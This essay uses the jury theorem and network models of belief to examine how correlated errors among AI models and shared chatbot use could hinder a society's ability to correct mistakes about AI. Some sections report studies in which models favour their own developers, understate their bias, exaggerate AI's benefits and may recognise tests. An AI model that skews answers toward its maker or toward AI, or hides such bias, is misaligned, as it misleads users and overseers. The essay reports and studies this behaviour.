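In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the *jury theorem*, which explains when large groups are reliable. Suppose that people vote on a yes-or-no question, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent, meaning one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses this theorem to test panels of AI models.

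If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters and 98% of the time with 101. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and with 101 voters it is right 2% of the time.

Now suppose all 101 voters ask the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time, and vote as it suggests. Each voter is right 60% of the time, and so is the majority, so 101 voters do no better than one. This is an extreme case of *correlated errors*, mistakes that several people or systems tend to make together, which make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

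Most groups are somewhere between these extremes. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, then

effective number of independent opinions = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The formula comes from averaging estimates. Averaging *n* estimates divides the variance of the error by *n* if the errors are independent, but only by the effective number if they are correlated.

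| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people count as about ten independent people, and so do a million, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. Consulting more people then hardly helps, but halving the correlation nearly doubles the effective number. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that this number summarizes how much information a group provides and doesn't predict how often its majority will be right.

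### Why a second model can raise an alarm

A second opinion can also help without any voting, because a disagreement warns people that at least one answer is wrong. Imagine that everyone relies on a single model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, it is wrong and nothing draws attention to the mistake. If people also consult a second model that is equally accurate, the benefit depends on how often the two make the same mistakes:

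| | One model | Two independent models | Two models, where the second is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any warning | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| Exactly one model wrong, which raises an alarm | Never | 18% | 8% |
| Chance that an answer is wrong if nothing contradicts it | 10% | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Disagreement exposes nine in ten of the first model's errors when the two models are independent, but only four in ten when they are correlated, and people may trust the remaining errors more because both models agree on them.

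Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects these figures to the correlation. When two models are each wrong with probability *p*,

chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times the correlation, so a correlation of about 0.56 gives the 6% in the right-hand column.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

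That correlation is realistic for some leading models. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors were correlated at 0.56 on average, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be. By the formula above, these three models from three companies count as about 1.4 independent ones.

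Earlier models showed the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, including 71 on a large multiple-choice test. When two of those 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. (The 60% in the table is instead how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.) Models from the same company had more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when different companies had built them. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes but may share more of those that remain.

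This also makes it harder to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated models weaker than itself, partly because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Nor does it necessarily help to ask many models and go with the majority. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral toward another, and their errors were so similar that they counted as about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent models of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would count as four to six votes on tasks of this kind, so people share errors too, but less. (The "right" answer was whatever most of 100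 people had chosen, which may make the human panels look better than they are.)

A majority can also overrule a model that has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, usually some model had the right answer and was outvoted. This illustrates Mill's case for dissenters on a small scale, along with its practical difficulty, since nobody knows in advance which dissenter is right.

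On some questions, no model disagrees with the others. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 developers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Those correlations can therefore look acceptable even when every model on the market fails on the same questions.

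Some of those 17 failures may be due to a flawed test, however. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 test questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong, and found that models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed. In those cases, their agreement was a clue that the answer key needed checking.

### Does it help to choose a very different model?

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. That share also depends on how often each model is wrong, and a less similar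 partner may be wrong more often.

Weaker models make different mistakes from stronger ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. At that correlation, a model that is right 92% of the time and one that is right 66% of the time will disagree on about 35% of questions. I calculate from these figures that the stronger model will be the one that is wrong in only about one in eight of those disagreements.

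 People who chase seven false alarms for every real one will probably stop paying attention to them.

These tests all measure models, but a society's errors become correlated only if people adopt the models' answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.77, but that figure is probably inflated. Two forecasters who put every event at about 50% would seem to share nearly all their errors, because both would be too low when an event happened and too high when it didn't.

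The more useful test followed 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Metaculus users' forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but mostly because both were moving toward the truth, and Spiro found no statistically significant influence beyond that. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users were also more accurate than all three models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

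### How discussion can destroy independence

People and models can also start with independent opinions and lose that independence by listening to each other. This happened to the simulated people in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, whose opinions converged more in groups than alone. Each of the 108 groups discussed a contested issue for ten rounds, starting with twelve people on each side and one neutral person.

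These groups rarely compromised. In 53 of them, every model that still took a position ended up on the same side, often at an extreme. Nearly two thirds of the fall in variety had happened by the second round. The researchers therefore recommend collecting each model's judgment before it is shown the others' judgments, and treating its later responses as arguments rather than additional votes.

They also tried to protect minority views by removing names, repeating arguments from a side that had nearly vanished, and sometimes making the case for the other side. This cut the number of one-sided groups from 53 to 5 but mostly delayed the loss of variety by about a round. The results come from small models, so they don't show that people would behave the same way.

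Even careful, rational people can have a similar problem. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) illustrates this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person in turn draws three marbles in private, then announces which color they think is more common. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but has already heard three people say "red." The first announcement alone cancels out that draw, so the fourth person sensibly says "red" too. Everyone after that reasons in the same way, so the group never learns what they drew.

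Economists call this an *information cascade*. In experiments, some people ignore the earlier announcements and report what their own marbles suggest. They may be wrong more often as a result, but they give everyone after them a new piece of evidence, so a stubborn dissenter can help a group even when mistaken.

### When a group learns more by sharing less

Shared information can also lead a group to stop looking too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. Doctors already understand the old treatment well, so only trials of the new one can show which is better. Each researcher works on the treatment they think is better.

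The new treatment is in fact better, but by bad luck the first two trials, run by researchers C and D, both count slightly against it. All four researchers see both results and update their beliefs correctly:

| Researcher | Confidence in the new treatment before the trials | Confidence after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

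Everyone now prefers the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again or discovers the mistake. If D had not seen C's result, D would still have been about 56% confident and would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated groups with different patterns of communication, running each pattern 10,000 times. Groups in which each person heard only from two neighbors found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone. In the less connected groups, a run of bad results misled only some members, while the rest kept testing. But good results spread more slowly, so these groups took longer to reach the truth.

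This seems to support keeping people somewhat isolated from each other, but only under some settings of the model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that the benefit of fewer connections fades when the new treatment is much better than the old one, or when each trial includes more patients, because a few unlucky results are then less likely to mislead everybody. Zollman himself now says there is no simple answer to whether more connections help people form reliable beliefs.

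The danger is greatest when evidence is weak and people stop gathering it once they have made up their minds. A chatbot that reports the same two disappointing trials to every researcher could do real harm then, but much less on a question that one large study can settle. A group can protect itself by keeping some members unaware of others' results, or by making sure someone keeps testing the unpopular option. In Zollman's example, the researchers could share every result and still pay D to run another trial.

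### When good evidence fails to settle an argument

More research won't end a disagreement if people ignore the results. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) starts from the same kind of model as Zollman, in which people gather evidence and do better if they believe the truth. It adds the assumption that people treat evidence as less certain when it comes from someone whose beliefs differ from their own. A group can then stay permanently split even though one side is right and has good evidence.

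A simplified example shows how. Three doctors hold different views about a new treatment that really is better. Anyone who is more than 50% confident in it runs a trial each round, and every trial favors it by odds of 1.5 to 1. Doctors give full weight to their own results. They give less weight to a colleague's result the further apart their beliefs are, and none if they are 50 or more percentage points apart. (I.e., the weight is 1 minus twice the gap.)

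| Round | Enthusiast | Waverer | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 45% | 25% |
| 1 | 86% | 48% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 51% | 25% |
| 3 | 94% | 63% | 29% |
| 4 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 5 | 98% | 85% | 33% |
| Later | Near 100% | Near 100% | 33% |

The skeptic ignores the enthusiast from the start, but begins to listen to the waverer when the waverer runs a trial in round 3. The waverer then becomes convinced faster than the skeptic does. By the end of round 5, their beliefs are more than 50 points apart, and the skeptic stops listening to the waverer too. Because the skeptic prefers the old treatment and never tests the new one, no further evidence can change the skeptic's mind.

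The split becomes permanent because the skeptic weighs a colleague's result by whether that colleague already agrees. General caution would not have caused it. If the skeptic had given every colleague's result a tenth of its full weight, whatever that colleague believed, the skeptic would have passed 50% by round 15 and started running trials too.

Discounting of this kind is sometimes reasonable, since someone who seems badly wrong about one thing may be careless about others. Zollman reports that three quite different types of model produce polarization when they combine distrust with new information, so the result doesn't depend on one particular rule. These models don't show how strongly real people discount evidence from the other side. In a study by He and colleagues, participants mostly accepted corrections from a chatbot with opposing politics, which suggests that the discount is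 often small. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that it can grow when people hear beforehand that a chatbot is biased against their party.

### Independent inquiry and shared standards

For disagreement to help a society find its mistakes, people have to reach their views through separate inquiry, so that someone is likely to notice an error. They also have to accept good evidence from people they disagree with, so that the correction spreads.

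| | People accept evidence from the other side | People ignore evidence from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **People investigate separately** | Someone notices the error and the correction spreads | Someone notices the error, but the correction stays in one camp |
| **People rely on the same source** | People agree quickly, and may all be wrong | The camps quarrel without either checking the source |

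To accept evidence from the other side, people need to share standards for judging it, but not values or conclusions. Two economists can disagree about whether tariffs are worthwhile and still agree that import records are a good way to find out who pays for them. They need to judge a study by how the data was gathered, whichever side the result favors.

The two conditions are in some tension, because people who share a standard can also share its flaws, as happened with the faulty test questions. Every researcher who uses the same bad price index will make the same error. Shared standards therefore have to be open to challenge too. This argument, like Hardt's result on retraining, is less useful for purely moral questions, such as whether a tariff is fair.

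A bitterly divided society may also have fewer independent opinions than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 people belong to two camps of 500, with a correlation of 0.5 between errors within each camp and none between the camps. Each camp counts as about two independent opinions, so the whole society counts as about four. If the correlation were instead 0.1 between any two people's errors, the 1,000 people would count as about ten, even though their society might look much more conformist. If the two camps err in opposite directions, the average of their views may be quite accurate, but that won't help if neither camp believes the average.

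Mill recognized this limit in the same chapter of *On Liberty*. He conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, because they reject a truth more fiercely when their opponents state it. He thought discussion mainly benefited calmer bystanders who listen to both sides. In the example of six people whose views AI had sorted into two tight camps, nobody was left in the middle to do that.

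## Which outcome makes errors about AI easier to notice?

Separate inquiry and shared standards of evidence are harder to maintain when the subject is AI, because many people will investigate it by asking an AI. A user who doubts a chatbot may ask it, or one much like it, whether the doubt is justified, whereas a reader who doubts a newspaper can buy a different one or visit the place it described.

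People can be wrong about AI in several ways. A company may overrate a system's reliability and stop checking its work. A government may not notice a gradual loss of human control, in which it never decides to hand over a task permanently but eventually has no employees who can still do it. People can also fear a harm that doesn't exist. A hospital that abandons a safe diagnostic tool because of a rumor will miss illnesses the tool would have caught, so a society needs to be able to dismiss false alarms too.

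If all the leading models understate how often they fail, everyone who asks them about it gets the same false reassurance, including the journalists and officials who are supposed to check. Economists can still find a mistake about tariffs in customs records, even if every leading model makes it. Records of AI failures exist too, but people may use AI to collect and summarize them.

### Four stages of correcting an error

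Suppose hospitals let an AI system check prescriptions, so that pharmacists look only at the ones it flags. Managers ask several chatbots whether pharmacists will still be able to catch dangerous prescriptions the system misses. Every leading model answers that they will, as long as they get a day of training each year. Suppose also that the models are wrong, and most pharmacists lose the skill within two years.

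To correct the error, someone has to notice it, say so, convince people in different groups, and get institutions to act. The table gives a rough judgment of how each stage would go in four kinds of society:

| | Someone notices | They say so | Other groups believe them | Institutions act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual bubbles** | Often, but many others raise false alarms | Mostly in private chats | Seldom, because each listener's chatbot supports what they already thought | Seldom, because people have no common complaint |
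| **One shared consensus** | Rarely, unless someone checks without AI | At some cost, since every chatbot contradicts them | Slowly at first, then almost all at once | Quickly, whether the consensus is right or wrong |
| **Rival camps with their own models** | More often, if the camps' models differ on this question | Freely within their own camp | Seldom | When their camp is in power, and perhaps only until it loses |
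| **Varied sources with common facts** | Often | Freely | Fairly often, once others can check the records | Fairly quickly, unless powerful interests resist |

A pharmacist whose hospital still checks every prescription by hand might compare notes with a friend at another hospital and realize that the friend's hospital is missing dangerous doses. Under a shared consensus, few pharmacists are in her position, because most hospitals took the same AI advice to stop checking by hand. When she speaks up, her colleagues ask a chatbot and hear that she is probably mistaken.

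In a society of bubbles, a manager who already distrusts AI gets help writing up her story, while one who likes AI is told that the other hospital was probably badly run. In a society of rival camps, the party that dislikes AI adopts her finding, and the other party dismisses it for that reason. She does best in the last kind of society, where hospitals that disagree about AI in general can all recheck a sample of old prescriptions by hand and compare results.

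A correction has to get through all four stages, so one very weak stage can outweigh several strong ones. If corrections have a 95% chance of getting through each of three stages but only a 10% chance at the fourth, a society corrects about 9% of its errors, compared with 13% if the chance is 60% at every stage. A society can therefore have plenty of dissenters, or act very efficiently, and still correct few of its errors.

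### What do chatbots tell people about AI?

The hospital example assumes that the leading models share a blind spot. Audits of models' answers about AI suggest that models share some errors, while other errors are specific to one company's models.

On the most extreme risk, models agree much more than people do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He compared their answers with those of AI researchers who had answered the same question in a 2023 survey:

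| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 10% | 5% |
| Mean estimate | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of estimates | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 percentage points | 23.0 percentage points |

Nobody knows whether 10% is too high or too low. But someone who hears that figure from one chatbot after another could easily think the question is fairly settled, even though about one researcher in twenty put the risk at 70% or more. The models' answers probably reflect what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that AI may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

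Asking a newer or a foreign model wouldn't help much. Estimates from models released since March 2026 had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for older ones. Chinese models gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, but only by about the difference between 10% and 12%. Kauk used a single English prompt and averaged five answers from each model, which hides some variation. Based on his figures for how much repeated answers differed, single answers would have a standard deviation of around 6 points, still far below the researchers' 23.

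Models that put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10% still tend to be too favorable to AI on more ordinary questions. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what kind of company to start. About 75% of the lists included something related to AI, usually in first place.

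That might just be good advice, so the researchers also asked for estimates they could check. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.0% on average, but by only 3.5% for similar jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more. All 11 models overestimated salaries by more for AI jobs than for the others, so a student who asked a second chatbot about an AI career would probably get the same kind of exaggeration.

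Models don't favor AI in every way. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), all eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms when researchers asked them directly. But Trabelsi and colleagues cite evidence that models may still prefer algorithms when they have to choose between the two. A hospital manager who asked a chatbot whether to trust people or software might get an answer that favored people, followed by a plan that relied heavily on software.

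Other errors concern a particular company. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and tested whether each company's models were more favorable when discussing its own controversies. On their scale, 0 means no favoritism and 1 means a model is entirely favorable to its maker and entirely unfavorable to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The researchers found no evidence of favoritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

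Finke and Casper tested three models from each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, and each company's newest model was the least partial. Companies may be fixing the problem, although Finke and Casper point out that newer models may also be better at recognizing a test.

Favoritism can affect an answer that isn't obviously about the company. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely it was that the "AI bubble" would pop, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. (This doesn't make Claude the worst model overall, since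 the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude first.)

A second chatbot from another company is useful against this kind of error, because there is no obvious reason for Google's model to be biased toward Anthropic. Finke and Casper recommend that journalists and researchers use systems from more than one company, or no AI at all, when they work on political topics.

People could also use AI to check AI, but the checker can be biased toward more capable models. Betley and colleagues took a set of answers written by a single model, labeled them as coming from different models, and asked coding agents to grade them. Every agent gave higher marks to answers labeled with a more capable model's name. An AI inspector might likewise give the hospital's system a better report just because a leading company had made it.

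Chatbots' answers about AI policy could matter even more than their estimates. *IssueBench* (2025), a large set of prompts for measuring political slant, opens with the example of a popular model that tends to write negatively about regulating AI and so could turn its users, and eventually society, against regulation. AI companies have a stake in that debate, but there seems to be much less research on how their chatbots discuss it than on how they discuss abortion or immigration.

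### The case for convergence, tested on Iraq

The best argument for convergence is that a warning is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. Laws about AI usually need votes from more than one faction, and agreements between countries need even broader support. Shared sources make that support easier to win because people start from the same facts. They also spread corrections quickly. If a developer learns that its chatbot is wrong about pharmacists, it can change the default answer, and millions of people will get the new one the next time they ask.

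Something like this happened with the ozone layer. In 1985, three British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, based on measurements from the ground. In 1987, governments agreed on a treaty to limit the chemicals responsible, and the US Senate approved it the next year by 83 votes to 0. But the scientists had needed their own instruments, because although a NASA satellite had recorded the same loss, its software had flagged the low readings as probable errors.

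A widely shared belief can be false, as American press coverage of Iraq in 2002 and 2003 shows. Before the invasion in March 2003, most American leaders and news organizations believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors who searched the country afterward found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

Some people had noticed at least part of the error. In the main intelligence assessment of October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. Energy Department experts doubted that Iraq had bought certain aluminum tubes, an important piece of the evidence, to enrich uranium. Two reporters for the Knight Ridder newspaper chain, Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel, had been writing about officials' misgivings since September.

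These doubts reached too few people. Howard Kurtz, who covered the media for the *Washington Post*, reviewed his own paper's record in August 2004. He found that in the months before the war, it had run more than 140 front-page stories that focused heavily on the administration's case. Days before the invasion, it put an article by Walter Pincus that questioned the evidence on page A17. Knight Ridder published its doubts more prominently, but it had no newspaper in Washington or New York.

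Television coverage was similar. In *Whose Views Made the News?* (2010), Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino examined all 1,434 evening news stories about Iraq on ABC, CBS and NBC in the eight months before the war. Bush administration officials were the most frequently quoted sources, while antiwar groups and Democrats who opposed the war were barely heard. Viewers could still hear plenty of objections, but mostly from foreigners. As with Vietnam, the networks found it hard to treat a question as open while most American leaders agreed on the answer.

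The consensus also seemed to have more evidence behind it than it did. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. In this extreme case of correlated errors, analysts who saw dozens of reports were often reading the same man's story.

Convergence did produce quick joint action, but that action was based on the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress authorized the war in October 2002 with votes from both parties. The error was corrected only after inspectors had searched the country, and by May 2004 *New York Times* editors had conceded that some of their coverage was "not as rigorous as it should have been."

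Even after the correction, University of Maryland researchers found in October 2004 that 72% of President Bush's supporters still believed Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction or a major program to develop them. So a society can accept an error from shared sources and then divide by party over the correction.

The Iraq case suggests that, under a consensus, getting doubts to readers may be harder than noticing errors. The right people knew enough to raise doubts, but editors put those doubts where few readers would see them. Chatbots could bury doubts in the same way without any editor deciding to. A model trained on that winter's newspapers would probably have learned much more from 140 front-page stories than from one on page A17. But unlike a front page, it might have immediately given Pincus's article to a user who asked for the best evidence against the war.

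### The case for fragmentation, tested on climate change

The best argument for fragmentation is that a dissenting view survives somewhere. Each camp has a motive to look for the other's mistakes and an audience that wants to hear about them. If one party's newspapers had been eager to discredit the case for war, Landay and Strobel would have had far more readers. The same applies to AI companies. Finke and Casper's results imply that rivals' models treat some of a company's controversies more harshly than its own models do, so people in a country with several competing developers are less likely to overlook one developer's failures.

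Climate change is a hard test for this argument, because Americans have divided over it for more than twenty years. In 1997 polls, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had already begun. *The Politicization of Climate Change* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) tracks answers to this question in national polls from 2001 to 2010. The share who thought the effects had begun rose from about 60% to about 70% among Democrats and fell from about 50% to about 30% among Republicans. During the same years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the main international body that assesses the science, became more confident that humans were causing most of the recent warming.

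A lack of information doesn't explain the gap. McCright and Dunlap found that education was associated with greater belief and concern among Democrats, but the link was weaker or even reversed among Republicans. We would expect roughly this pattern if people discount evidence from the other side, since educated people tend to know better which side a claim comes from.

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) found that news coverage of climate change contained many messages from Democratic politicians. They argue that Republican voters became skeptical partly in reaction to those messages, rather than by following skeptics in their own party. If they are right, politicians who endorse a true warning can make it less credible to the other party's voters.

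The effects on policy were serious but not total. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes, then repealed much of it in 2025 with no Democratic votes. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A company deciding whether to build a power plant that will run for forty years can't rely on these policies staying in place.

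Americans got through the first two stages easily. Scientists noticed the problem and said so for decades, but many people in one camp didn't believe them. Fragmentation also mostly protected the mistaken view. Rival camps keep minority opinions alive whether or not they are true, and a society still needs a way to find out which ones deserve attention. One benefit of the division was that scientists always had a large audience that believed them, which they might not have had if the whole country had settled on the wrong answer.

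Two cases can't show which outcome is generally worse, and both had causes other than the media. An administration wanted a war in Iraq, and some energy companies paid to spread doubt about climate science. But the cases do suggest that consensus and division carry different dangers. The consensus on Iraq led to a disastrous decision within months, and most news organizations accepted the correction within about a year and a half of the invasion. The division over climate change has made policy slower and less stable for a quarter of a century.

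Errors about AI might be harder to correct than errors about weapons or temperatures. Inspectors could search a suspected weapons site, and thermometers kept recording temperatures regardless of what people believed. The hospital in the example can only find out whether its pharmacists have lost their skill if someone decides to test them, and the chatbots' reassurance gives managers a reason not to.

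Rival camps wouldn't necessarily help either. A conservative chatbot and a liberal one could give conflicting answers about immigration but the same false reassurance about pharmacists, because their developers trained them on similar text. Political variety exposes an error about AI only if the camps or their models also differ about AI.

### Is concern about AI dividing by party?

American opinion about AI currently looks more like opinion about climate change around 2000 than like opinion about climate change today. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI in the US is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too quickly." *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it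 is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

More Americans are negative than positive about AI, however pollsters word the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys based on random samples and found this in every one. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

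Concern about AI has grown as more people have used chatbots. If chatbots exaggerate the benefits of AI, they haven't yet made the public enthusiastic. But widespread concern doesn't prove that the public has correctly identified a danger. People can agree that AI is moving too fast for different reasons, such as expecting to lose their jobs, disliking data centers or fearing extinction, and some of their fears may be wrong.

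The agreement shows signs of weakening. According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, but the parties were level in 2025. By June 2026, Democrats were the more concerned party by 7 points, according to Roser's figures. YouGov asked about the pace of AI and its risks in two polls, YouGov (2026), from around the start of June, and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September.

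| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

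The 5-point and 22-point gaps over the pace of AI come from different pollsters, so they don't show that the gap quadrupled in one summer. YouGov also uses a panel that people can sign up for, a method that Roser avoided. Pew's series is a safer guide to the trend, and its gap is still small. The 24-point gap concerns how *serious* the risks are. Republicans and Democrats can both be worried while Democrats are much more likely to be very worried, and that difference could determine whether a politician thinks the issue is worth fighting over.

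The parties also differ over whom they trust. The Washington Times (2026) reports a poll in which Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans viewed them much more favorably. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and Republicans were again the most trusting group. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats have also become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI.

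Much of this may be a reaction to the party in power. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, while even leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown. A Democrat who wants regulation might reasonably doubt that this administration will regulate well. If so, some of the gap could close or reverse after the next change of president, as it seems to have done since 2023.

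Neither party is yet clearly more trusted on AI. In Labow's report, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. The parties gave similar priority to human control, protecting workers and innovation, but disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. Merkley and Stecula's explanation suggests that a warning about human control will spread further if politicians from both parties give it and don't tie it to subjects the parties already disagree on.

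### Which outcome is harder to leave?

Which outcome a society reaches matters less if the society can easily reverse it. A shared consensus seems the easiest to reverse, because a few companies could change their default answers within days. But somebody would first have to persuade those companies, and Finke and Casper's results suggest that they may not judge their own failures neutrally. Research on lock-in suggests that an error could also spread through the web, the training data and the opinions of human raters, in which case a developer might correct one model and find the same mistake in the next.

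Rival camps have the opposite problem. Their disagreement makes it obvious that something is wrong, but no company or official can quickly end the distrust between millions of people, and the climate case suggests that it can last for decades. When each person is in a separate bubble, anyone can turn off a chatbot's memory in a few seconds, but people who feel well informed have little reason to do so.

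*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to think that some errors about AI can't be corrected if people notice them late. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and both have to give something in return. If AI takes over more of these roles, strikes, boycotts and even votes could lose their force, even if no AI system rebels. Losses in one area would make the others harder to defend. For example, companies that no longer needed many workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that protect people. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be permanent.

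People might see this coming, especially if they had excellent AI advisers who served their interests, though this assumes the advisers are accurate about AI. If all of them understate the risk of relying on them, as in the hospital example, people will hear that everything is fine during the years when they could still change course. Voters could also write laws to protect their power while they still have it, but they would have to agree in time, and rival camps are worst at that.

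If the argument is even partly right, delays in noticing or correcting errors about AI matter more than they did with Iraq. The correction about Iraq came after the harm, but it could still influence elections and newsrooms because voters and readers still had power over them. A correction that came after institutions had stopped depending on people might change nothing. Both outcomes are then dangerous, because a shared consensus can delay the first warning and rival camps can delay the response to it.

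False alarms also do harm, sometimes permanently, since patients may die when a hospital gives up a good system. But a hospital that wrongly stops using AI can start again next month, while one that wrongly stops training pharmacists may need years to replace them.

Independent checks can take little work by comparison. Suppose the hospital rechecks 10,000 old prescriptions by hand. If the chatbots' reassurance is right, it should expect to find about two dangerous ones that everyone missed. If it finds ten, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because chance would produce that many in fewer than one in 10,000 rechecks of this size. Supporters and opponents of AI could both accept that result without trusting any chatbot or each other. But the hospital needs someone who can still recognize a dangerous prescription, and such people may be hard to find if every hospital took the chatbots'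 advice.
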